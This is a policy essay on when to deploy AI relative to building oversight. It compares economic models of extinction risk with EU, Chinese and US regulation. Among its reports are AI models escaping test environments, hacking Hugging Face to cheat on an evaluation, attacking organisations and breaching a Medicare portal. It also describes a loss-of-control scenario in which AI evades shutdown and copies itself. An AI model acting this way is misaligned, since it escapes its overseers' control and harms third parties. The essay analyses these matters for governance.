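In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long people should use an AI that makes them much richer but might kill everyone. In his first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a constant yearly risk of human extinction. People should keep using it until the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the extinction risk.

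Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times average consumption. If the risk is 1% a year, the limit on this ratio is 10, so people should start using the AI. At a risk of 2%, they should never start, because the limit is 5 and the ratio is already above it.

As people get richer, they value extra spending less and staying alive more. How fast this happens depends on their relative risk aversion, which also determined whether deregulating banks was worth the crises. With a value of 1 and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, people should use the AI for 40 years. They would become 55 times richer if they survived, but would face a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a value of 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they would be 57% richer and would have taken a 4% risk.

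In a second model, people face the whole risk at once when they adopt the AI. With relative risk aversion of 2, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9%. Unlimited wealth would raise this only to 7.1%. But if AI also halved the normal death rate, they should accept a risk of up to 29%. This is because longer lives directly offset the risk of dying, while extra money matters less to people as they get richer.

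Neither model allows waiting to make AI safer. Jones acknowledges this and says it may be best to delay until safety work has lowered the risk. Tom Houlden added pauses to the model in *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs* (2024), and a correction in August 2025 showed that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

### Deaths during the delay

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) models a risk that falls over time and counts the people who die during the wait. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing, and Bostrom assumes that a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could prevent most of these deaths. Average remaining life expectancy would then rise from 40 years to about 1,400. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, launching would raise life expectancy even with a 97% chance of killing everyone.

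The choice is less extreme if people can wait for safety work. Let *p* be the risk of a fatal launch today and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it. Let *m*₀ be the current yearly death rate (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The best delay in years is then:

(1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch at once. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these delays for different levels of risk and safety progress:

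| Risk of a fatal launch today | Risk falls by 1% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

In the 10% column, a year of safety work lowers a 20% risk by about 2 percentage points. About 2.5% of people die during that year, although a fifth of them would have died in a failed launch anyway. The gain and the loss almost cancel out, so a long wait isn't worthwhile. If the risk is 50%, the first year lowers it by 5 points and waiting clearly saves lives.

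The results depend on how much longer people would live and how much they value the distant future. If superintelligence added only 20 years to life expectancy, the highest acceptable risk in the simple choice would fall from 97% to 33%. When Bostrom discounts future years of life by 3% a year, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year grows from 8 months to 2.6 years. The deaths also count against a delay only if it postpones the cures, which holding back an AI hiring tool for a year would not do.

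Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have built an AI system, because they can then study it directly. He therefore favours building it quickly and then pausing before full deployment, often for a few months or years. Tests during the pause could show whether the system is safe. In one of his scenarios, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2. In another, it lengthens the wait from 3.9 years to 5.1 and reduces the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. But he notes that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to change their plans in response, and ensuring this is much of an oversight institution's purpose.

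Olle Häggström, who also writes about the risks of AI, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly an argument for rushing. In *Full Speed Ahead* he calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says the paper leaves out important considerations, including the interests of future generations, and that its models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

### Why the models disagree

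The four models differ most in what people gain and lose by waiting.

| Model | Gain from waiting | Loss from waiting | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Information that arrives with time | Extra output, which is small at first | Adopt over several decades |
| Gans, when only use reveals harm | No information | Benefits and a chance to learn | Start early if use is reversible |
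| Jones | No fall in risk | Fast growth, and perhaps longer lives | Use AI only if the risk is low enough |
| Bostrom | A safer system | Lives that AI could have saved | Usually a short delay, but longer if the risk is high |

Some of these differences arise because the models describe different kinds of AI and harm. An AI tutor may do damage that appears only in real classrooms, and schools can stop using it, so Gans's case for early use applies fairly well. His case is much weaker for a system that might kill everyone, because nobody would be left to act on what early use revealed.

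Other differences are about values. Bostrom counts only people who are alive today, while Jones also counts people born later. Giving future people more weight lowers the acceptable risk in Jones's model if AI only brings wealth, but raises it sharply if AI also lowers the death rate, because many future people would live longer. In one version with unlimited wealth and relative risk aversion of 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% without the lower death rate, but rises from about 30% to 91% with it.

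None of the models includes the time it takes to build an overseer or the effect of early deployment on that time. A government could accept every number in Acemoglu and Lensman's example and still not know whether to create its regulator before the first industry switches or ten years later. In the worked example, when to create the regulator is the most important question when unsupervised use does more good than harm.

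The models also mostly assume that someone can choose the date and enforce it. Bostrom lists many ways a real pause could go wrong. Work could move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes, or the rules could add paperwork without making anything safer. A pause on new AI models might also let computing power and methods build up, so progress would be more sudden when the pause ended. Each of these would reduce what a government gains by waiting, even if it had estimated the benefits and harms correctly.

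## In what order has AI oversight been built so far?

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, no government had a regulator for general-purpose AI. Within a year, China required companies to file with the government before releasing chatbots to the public. The EU wrote a broad law and is still setting up many of the authorities that will enforce it. The United States has a federal testing centre that cannot compel anyone to cooperate, a few state laws, and voluntary promises from companies.

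| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 2023 | China requires many public generative AI services to file before launch |
| August 2024 | The EU's AI Act enters into force |
| August 2025 | The Act's duties for general-purpose models begin, without enforcement |
| January 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect |
| August 2026 | The EU's AI Office gains the power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models |
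| September 2026 | Companies sign the voluntary White House Accord |
| January 2027 | Laws in New York and Illinois take effect |
| December 2027 | EU duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin |
| 2028 | Illinois begins to require yearly audits; EU duties for high-risk AI inside products begin |

### The EU's law came before its overseers

The AI Act bans some uses of AI and places duties on high-risk systems, such as those used to hire staff or control critical infrastructure. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, explains that under the Act, national authorities supervise most AI systems and the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models.

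A high-risk system must meet the Act's requirements before a company may sell it. Some systems also need an outside assessor, and a national authority must approve the assessors before they can start. Another national authority monitors systems already on sale and can demand documents, test systems and impose fines.

Companies also need technical standards that turn the Act's general duties into specific engineering tasks, and a European committee is drafting them in ten areas. According to Hogue-Spears in *China's AI rules decide launch dates. Europe's will too*, the first draft went out for public comment on 30 October 2025, nine months before the high-risk duties were due to begin.

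Member states were also late in naming their authorities. The deadline was 2 August 2025, and *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found most states behind schedule a week before it. By March 2026, the European Commission's list of national contact points covered only 8 of the 27 countries, according to Marcelin. In April the Commission still had no entry for Austria, and some other countries had yet to confirm their choice. Denmark had not named a supervisor a year after the deadline, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). National authorities gained their enforcement powers in August 2026, but enforcement can begin only once a country has set up its authority (Data Protection Report, 2026).

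### Postponing the duties

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that legislators separated this change from a larger package so that it would pass in time. The new law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties would have begun.

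The legislators postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. They cited delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities.

The EU postponed the duties on high-risk AI systems and let companies go on selling new ones. Putting oversight first would have meant keeping those systems off the market until the authorities were ready. The postponement can reasonably be defended, because without standards companies would have had to guess what the law required, and in some countries nobody could have enforced it. The original date might also have given weak new authorities more than they could handle, as Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock warn. But the postponement also took pressure off governments that had already missed one deadline.

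The EU postponed only some of its rules. Its first bans took effect in February 2025, and most of the duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI began on time in August 2026. The July law added bans on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of people without their consent.

### Systems already on sale

High-risk systems that reach the market before the new dates will be exempt from the Act's high-risk duties unless their design later changes significantly. The July law clarified that if one copy is sold before those dates, every later copy of the same design is also exempt.

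Suppose a company first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 and a competitor launches a similar one in January 2028. The competitor must meet all the high-risk duties. The first company can keep selling its tool to new employers for years without meeting them, as long as it does not change the design. If the tool is meant for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

Paech's *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment* compares AI rules with financial regulation before 2008 and criticises the exemption for systems launched before the rules apply. A longer wait lets more systems become established without following the rules. Companies also have a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid a redesign that might make the system safer but would end its exemption.

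The exemption may still do less lasting damage than the one for older chemicals in the United States, because companies usually replace software sooner than chemical formulas. That will depend largely on which updates the authorities count as significant.

### The AI Office starts work

The postponement did not affect the rules for general-purpose models. Their developers have had duties since 2 August 2025, and developers of the riskiest models must also evaluate them and assess their risks. But *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (高, 2026) explains that the Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year.

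On 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office gained the power to demand documents and order changes. It can now also test models before release, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Office therefore has a legal right to information, a right that Britain's AI Security Institute lacks. However, the unit that uses these powers had only 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

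Shortly before the powers began, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment. They used an unknown software flaw to reach the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Anthropic said its Claude model had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

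On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the escapes in October. By late November it had asked for more details, including how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

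Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The AI Office's mandate may not cover these incidents, because the Act exempts research and both companies' models escaped during testing. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt in October. Bloomberg's sources thought the escapes could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but Stanciuc reports that legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers this. If it doesn't, the AI Office can supervise a model once a company sells it to the public but may have little power over it before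 then, while only its developer is using it.

The office's competence is also in doubt. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission faced criticism in October over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The following month, three campaign groups and several researchers and members of the European Parliament wrote to EU leaders to point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about their own models. A regulator that cannot check a developer's test results has to trust them, much as Chile's bank supervisor relied on figures that gave little idea of the coming losses.

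The Act does not require the AI Office to approve a general-purpose model before release, so a slow or understaffed office need not delay a launch. Companies may still launch later in Europe because they fear a fine or need time to prepare documents. Outsiders can't easily measure such delays. Cornelißen reports that the Commission would not comment when reporters asked in September which versions of the models were available in the EU.

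### China's filing rule

China's rules for public generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023. Hogue-Spears, an independent researcher who wrote a book on Chinese AI, describes how a company gets a service onto the market:

1. The company works out whether its service could shape public opinion. If so, the filing rule applies.
2. It files with the regulator and passes a security assessment.
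3. It launches the service and displays the filing information to users.
4. It labels AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's hidden data. This duty began on 1 September 2025, and app stores must check for it when they list an AI app.

Baidu, a large search company, opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the general public 16 days after the rules took effect. It could do this quickly because it already had staff and systems for moderating search results and keeping records for the authorities. By April 2026, 868 large models had completed the filing process.

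The Cyberspace Administration of China, which runs the filing process, already supervised online content when generative AI arrived. China could therefore extend an existing institution, as the United States did with the FDA in 1938. A country that had to create a new regulator would probably need to wait longer.

The Cyberspace Administration has a mandate, gets information through the filings, and can keep a service off the market. Its long experience is with online content, which may be of limited help in judging whether a model could assist a cyberattack. It answers to the leadership of the Communist Party, so it is not independent of political orders. The filing rule depends on a service's influence over public opinion, so it does not cover a model that a company uses only internally, however dangerous.

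The number of filings does not measure how strict the process is, and Hogue-Spears doesn't report how many companies the regulator turned away or how long the others waited. The filing requirement also seems not to have kept every non-compliant product off the market. By 6 July 2026, the first stage of a national enforcement campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and services that broke the rules, though many of these may have been small apps with minor faults such as missing labels.

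### The United States builds in pieces

The federal government's main technical body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. Baird (2026) points out in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* that NIST helps develop agreed standards and is not a regulator. The center's work on Fable 5 showed that it has testing skill, but it depends on developers for access and cannot punish them.

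Congress has not given any agency a general mandate for frontier AI. Baird, a former adviser to the commerce secretary, wrote in October 2026 that Congress was unprepared and far from agreeing with the president on the government's role.

California and New York have passed AI safety laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks describing how they will manage serious risks. It also protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a framework and report such incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

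Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier AI developers, but the audits do not begin until 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Until then, state officials will have to rely mainly on what companies publish and report.

These laws give states a mandate, some information and some power to punish, but developers do not need a state's permission to release a model. The penalties are also small for the largest companies. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, that is 0.002% of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be 3%, or $1.5 billion.

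The White House has relied on voluntary commitments. President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026).

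The companies are therefore due to hire their auditors before the minimum standards are ready. The auditors can use the extra month to learn how the companies work. But each company hires its own auditor and can look for a lenient one, just as steamboat owners could look for lenient inspectors under the 1838 law.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some companies have begun to let outsiders examine their work from within. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, nearly the same access as its own employees. Anthropic compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. According to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

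OpenAI announced similar agreements in November with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. But OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask to delay publication, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

Embedded evaluators could notice dangers that a regulator would miss, because they can see models while companies are still using them internally. They also have skills that many governments struggle to hire. But they have no power to stop a model or fine its developer. METR has access only by agreement with the company it examines, without the legal right of entry that a bank examiner has. If a company ended such an agreement after a critical report, the evaluator could complain publicly but could not force the company to restore its access.

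OpenAI also chose to pause training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the changes that followed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

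OpenAI therefore requires a model to pass a safety check before the company uses it internally, which neither China's filing rule nor the American state laws require. The check may improve safety, and the company created it much faster than a legislature could have. But the people who decide whether a model is safe enough work for the company that wants to use it.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that can carry out tasks on its own) breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

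The delay would have mattered more if the breach had been serious. For about three months, the government did not know about the breach, so it could not investigate it, warn anyone affected, look for similar breaches or use it to decide whether other public systems needed better protection. Overseers can't learn from incidents that nobody reports to them, which weakens the argument by supporters of early deployment that overseers learn from real use.

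Paech draws the same lesson from the 2008 financial crisis, when banks' risks had built up where supervisors could not see them. He argues that governments need to create reporting duties before a crisis. A reporting duty need not delay deployment, so it is among the least disruptive parts of an oversight institution to build in advance.

A reporting duty in one place may not help a government elsewhere. California's 15-day reporting rule was already in force when the agent breached the Australian portal, but the breach may not have met the law's definition of a critical safety incident, and a report to California might not have reached Australia.

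### How far oversight has fallen behind

ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025 (Tech.eu, *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman*). By September 2026, OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users across its products (*DevDay 2026 Recap*).

If wide use began in 2023, the EU took about three years to catch up with general-purpose models, assuming that the AI Office proves able to restrain a developer. American regulators needed decades to catch up with earlier technologies, but AI also spread much faster. In three years it went from an experiment for most people to something that more than a billion use every week, so most of its growth still came before the EU caught up.

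AI systems also changed quickly. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). Thirteen months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). The EU has postponed its duties for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, three months longer than the time between those two results. By the time the duties apply, the systems on sale may be very different from those legislators had in mind in 2024.

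This table compares the main overseers by the five parts of an oversight institution:

| Overseer | Mandate | Access to information | Competence | Power to sanction | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | General-purpose models, but unclear for testing | Legal right since August 2026 | Small staff | Fines, restriction and recall | Part of the Commission, a political body |
| EU national authorities | Most other AI systems, with high-risk duties from December 2027 | Legal right where the authority exists | Uneven, and some authorities were missing in 2026 | Fines and withdrawal | Varies by country |
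| Cyberspace Administration of China | Public services that can shape opinion | Filings and security assessments | Experienced with content, less clear for other dangers | Can block a launch | None from the Communist Party |
| US federal testing centre | Testing and standards | Only if developers agree | Some testing skill | None | Part of the Commerce Department |
| California, New York and Illinois | Large frontier developers | Published frameworks and incident reports | Largely untested | Fines, but no approval before release | Separate from the companies |
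| Embedded evaluators | Set by agreement | Extensive at Anthropic for METR, narrower for others | High | None | Limited, because the company controls access |

China came closest to building oversight before deployment. It had a working regulator and a filing rule before the general public could use Ernie Bot, Baidu's chatbot. But oversight came first only for services offered to the public, and mainly for the risks the Chinese government cared about most.

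The EU chose to build oversight while companies deployed AI. It wrote its law early, let AI sales continue, and set up the overseers over several years. Once the high-risk rules apply, new high-risk systems will have to meet them before sale, which is closer to putting oversight first. For systems that reach the market before then, the order is closer to deployment first, and many of them will be exempt until their makers redesign them.

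California, New York and Illinois have also built oversight while companies deploy AI, starting with reports and adding audits later. The US federal government is harder to classify. It has a testing centre, a voluntary testing framework and promises of outside audits, which look like the early stages of building oversight alongside deployment. But no federal law requires it to turn these into an institution that can restrain developers. If Congress creates one only after a serious accident, federal oversight will have come after deployment.

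## Is there a good case for putting oversight first with AI?

The argument for holding AI back until a working oversight institution exists has five premises:

1. Deploying AI without supervision risks grave or irreversible harm.
2. Oversight that starts after deployment arrives slowly, or people who have profited from the delay block it.
3. A government can build a competent oversight institution in advance.
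4. Governments can make companies wait, including companies in other countries.
5. The wait costs less than the harm it prevents.

Someone who accepts all five premises should favour waiting. The argument sometimes holds without one of them. For example, if a system would do more harm than good without supervision, waiting makes sense even if oversight would follow soon after deployment. Most people in the 2026 debate accept some premises and doubt others, which is why they propose such different policies.

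### What financial regulation can teach

Financial regulators have already faced several of these problems. In *Regulatory governance of the digital economy*, a study for the OECD, Paech and Cohen (2026) identified six challenges for regulators from eighteen case studies of the 2008 crisis and the rise of digital finance. The examples in this table come from Paech's own summary.

| Challenge | In finance | In digital technology |
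|---|---|---|
| Companies know more than supervisors | Before 2008, about $60 trillion of bank-like business was almost entirely out of regulators' sight | Companies disclose how their systems work partially, late or not at all |
| Recognising risks to the whole system | Losses spread through connected institutions | Many firms depend on the same few suppliers of chips, computing and models |
| Adapting the rules | The industry changed faster than the law | AI changes faster still |
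| Acting before practices become entrenched | Reversing them later was difficult | They become entrenched sooner |
| Making regulation effective | Reforms worked where governments paid for staff and data | The cost will probably be at least as high |
| Coordinating across borders | Supervisors could agree on stability as a goal | Governments disagree about privacy, competition and free expression |

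Paech also compares how governments handled failing banks. Officials improvised when Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, with chaotic results. They handled Silicon Valley Bank's failure in a more orderly way because they had prepared procedures in advance. The American government's use of export law against Fable 5 in June 2026 was closer to the improvised response.

Paech thinks regulators should be able to act on a risk assessment before any harm occurs. A government could give them that power, prepare for emergencies and hire skilled staff without making any company delay deployment. The comparison with finance is therefore a good argument for building institutions early, but the argument for delaying deployment needs more support.

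### Could unsupervised AI do irreversible harm?

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues explain how people might permanently lose control of AI. Developers train AI systems with rewards that only approximate what they want, so a system may learn to pursue a different goal. A capable enough system could then gain money and influence, copy itself to servers around the world and avoid attempts to stop it. Bengio and colleagues think that being unprepared for this would be far worse than preparing too early.

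Similar worries led to a public statement on superintelligence, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The signatories want superintelligence banned until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and control it, and until the public strongly supports building it. More than 71,000 people have signed, according to the institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*.

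In the press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), Bengio says scientists should first work out how to design AI systems that cannot harm people. Other signatories argue that narrower AI tools could bring most of the benefits in medicine and science. In a poll the institute released with the statement, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

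The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, says this is not a ban in the usual sense, because it only asks for adequate safety measures. But nobody could legally develop superintelligence until both conditions were met, and the statement does not specify who would decide whether they had been met. The statement is also stricter than a proposal to delay deployment until an overseer is ready, because it restricts development.

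The AI agents that escaped from test environments in 2026 make it harder to assume that developers can contain what they build. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, August (2026) writes that OpenAI staff had seen warning signs for weeks before any outsider knew. By late September, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents. These events don't show that a permanent loss of control is likely. They also happened during testing, so a rule that delayed only public release would not have prevented them.

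Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are the best-known critics of this view of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies. Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to take decades, because businesses must first build products, reorganise their work and deal with existing regulation.

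Slow adoption is a reason to expect fewer sudden job losses, but it gives little protection against misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, noting that an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before doing harm. Their answer to misuse is resilience, which means making society better at withstanding and recovering from attacks.

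They give the example of automated tools for finding software flaws, which have been far better than unaided people for years and which anyone can download. Defenders gained from the tools because they had deeper access to their own systems than attackers did. Similarly, someone who wanted to make a biological weapon with an AI model's advice would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can make all of these harder to get, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

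Resilience is a good answer to many kinds of misuse, but Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Kapoor and Narayanan also say that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now. Resilience is a weaker answer to loss of control, because Bengio and colleagues expect advanced AI systems to get around human-made defences eventually.

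Most harm from AI will probably be repairable, like the harm from deregulating banks too early. Chile's bank rescues cost about 17% of GDP, but the country later built a strong financial sector. An employer can likewise stop using an unfair hiring tool. The risk of irreversible harm is mainly a reason to hold back a small number of very capable systems and any model whose weights the developer plans to release.

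### Would late oversight be slow or blocked?

American regulators took decades to catch up with earlier technologies, and Congress may again be too slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), notes that in four years, AI models went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Congress can take several years to pass one law.

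Amodei also explains why it was hard to start overseeing AI sooner. A few years ago AI looked like another consumer app, so few policymakers saw a need to act. Those who did could not know which policies would suit it. This is the Collingridge dilemma, and it makes it harder for policymakers to catch up with a technology that changes within months.

It is less clear that the people who profit from AI will block oversight, as the early winners of post-communist reform often did. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares proposals from three leading AI executives, all of whom want outsiders to test frontier models before release:

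| Executive | Existing model | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft | A federal agency that can block a release from its first day |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | FINRA, the industry-funded body that supervises American stockbrokers | A standards body with reviews that start as voluntary and may become compulsory |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | International Atomic Energy Agency | An international body, led by the United States, that certifies countries and companies |

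This looks like what supporters of Russia's mass privatisation hoped for, with rich owners asking for rules that would restrain them. But owners who are already ahead can also support rules that keep competitors out. Russia's new business elites accepted a stronger central bank but opposed open competition. Axios reports fears that AI rules could also shut out competitors, because the largest developers already have the lawyers and security teams that a complex certification process would require.

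In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that when Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company can sincerely want a slower race and still prefer rules that keep it ahead.

Hassabis partly answers the worry about small competitors by exempting every model below the frontier. But a start-up that reached the frontier would face the same review as Google and have far fewer lawyers to handle it.

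Restrictions that companies accept to their own disadvantage are better evidence of their willingness to accept oversight than their proposals are. Anthropic has committed to a trial in which it waits 14 days before using a new model in its own AI research. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that continuing this practice would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The wait is a real disadvantage for a company in a close race, but it is too short to show whether Anthropic would accept a much longer one from a regulator.

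The evidence that late oversight will be slow is stronger than the evidence that companies will stop it. If companies' current support for oversight is genuine but temporary, governments have a reason to pass laws while it lasts.

### Can a government build a competent overseer in advance?

In Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, the new standards body would gain power in stages:

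1. It sets benchmark scores that define a frontier model and updates them as AI improves.
2. Developers voluntarily submit frontier models up to 30 days before release. The body and government laboratories test them for dangerous skills in areas such as hacking and biology, and for attempts to deceive people or get around safeguards.
3. Once the tests have proved reliable, a frontier model must pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States. This could apply to foreign models and to those with open weights.
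4. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body coordinates a slowdown among the leading developers.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind argues that AI is advancing faster than people's understanding of it, and that even experts disagree about what comes next. He calls for a U.S.-led global watchdog, which industry would mostly fund so that it could afford top researchers and large amounts of computing power. He wanted it running within months, ideally by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

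Hassabis's plan starts as concurrent building and becomes oversight first for later models. This gives the staff time to practise before companies depend on their decisions, and reduces the risk of giving a weak organisation too much to do too soon. But the voluntary stage could last indefinitely, because he sets no date for ending it and does not say who would decide that the tests work.

Three former officials and policy researchers examined the plan in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy support building such a body but identify five unsolved problems:

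- **Independence.** Companies would pay for their own evaluation, as banks paid the agencies that rated their securities before 2008.
- **National security.** Test results could reveal new weapons, and a body with early access to every frontier model would attract foreign spies.
- **Legitimacy.** Allies may not accept standards from an American body funded by industry. The public may distrust one that ignores jobs and privacy.
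- **Access and talent.** Companies now decide what evaluators can see, and they employ most of the people who know how to test frontier models.
- **Measurement.** Researchers have no settled way to assess these models, which can also change after a test.

Nguyen and colleagues treat these problems as design requirements, not reasons to delay the project. They would use only non-industry money to set the standards and have companies pay for shared testing equipment. This would keep companies from influencing the definition of "safe", but the government would have to fund the standards work itself.

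The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, prefers a public agency because of current risks and growing public concern. It would have about five members and could investigate companies, require reports, make rules and impose fines. It could also issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. Sunstein leaves open whether it should license AI systems, so his commission could supervise AI without making anyone wait for approval.

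He would like the commission to be independent, but the Supreme Court has recently rejected most independent agencies. A president could publicly promise not to dismiss members without good reason, but nobody could enforce that promise. So an American government may be unable to guarantee the commission's independence at the start, however long it waits.

Bengio and colleagues also doubt that governments can quickly build the expertise to test AI reliably. Current tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot rule one out, because a model may behave differently in a slightly different setting. Bengio and colleagues would therefore make developers prove that their systems are safe enough. The regulator would check the developer's evidence instead of having to find every danger itself, though it would still need enough skill to recognise a bad argument.

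Another option is to spread expertise among many institutions. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, calls testing before deployment essential but doubts that one global body should run the system. When a program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet in 1988, nobody had a coordinated way to respond. Separate response teams then formed in different countries and industries, and from 1990 an international forum helped them share information. Komaitis wants AI evaluators to work similarly. For example, a researcher in Nairobi may notice problems with language or public services that a laboratory in California would miss.

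Such a network could supply much of the skill that a regulator needs. But the internet's response teams mostly repaired damage and shared warnings, and with AI somebody must also have the power to stop a dangerous model. A national regulator could have that power and rely on the network for evidence.

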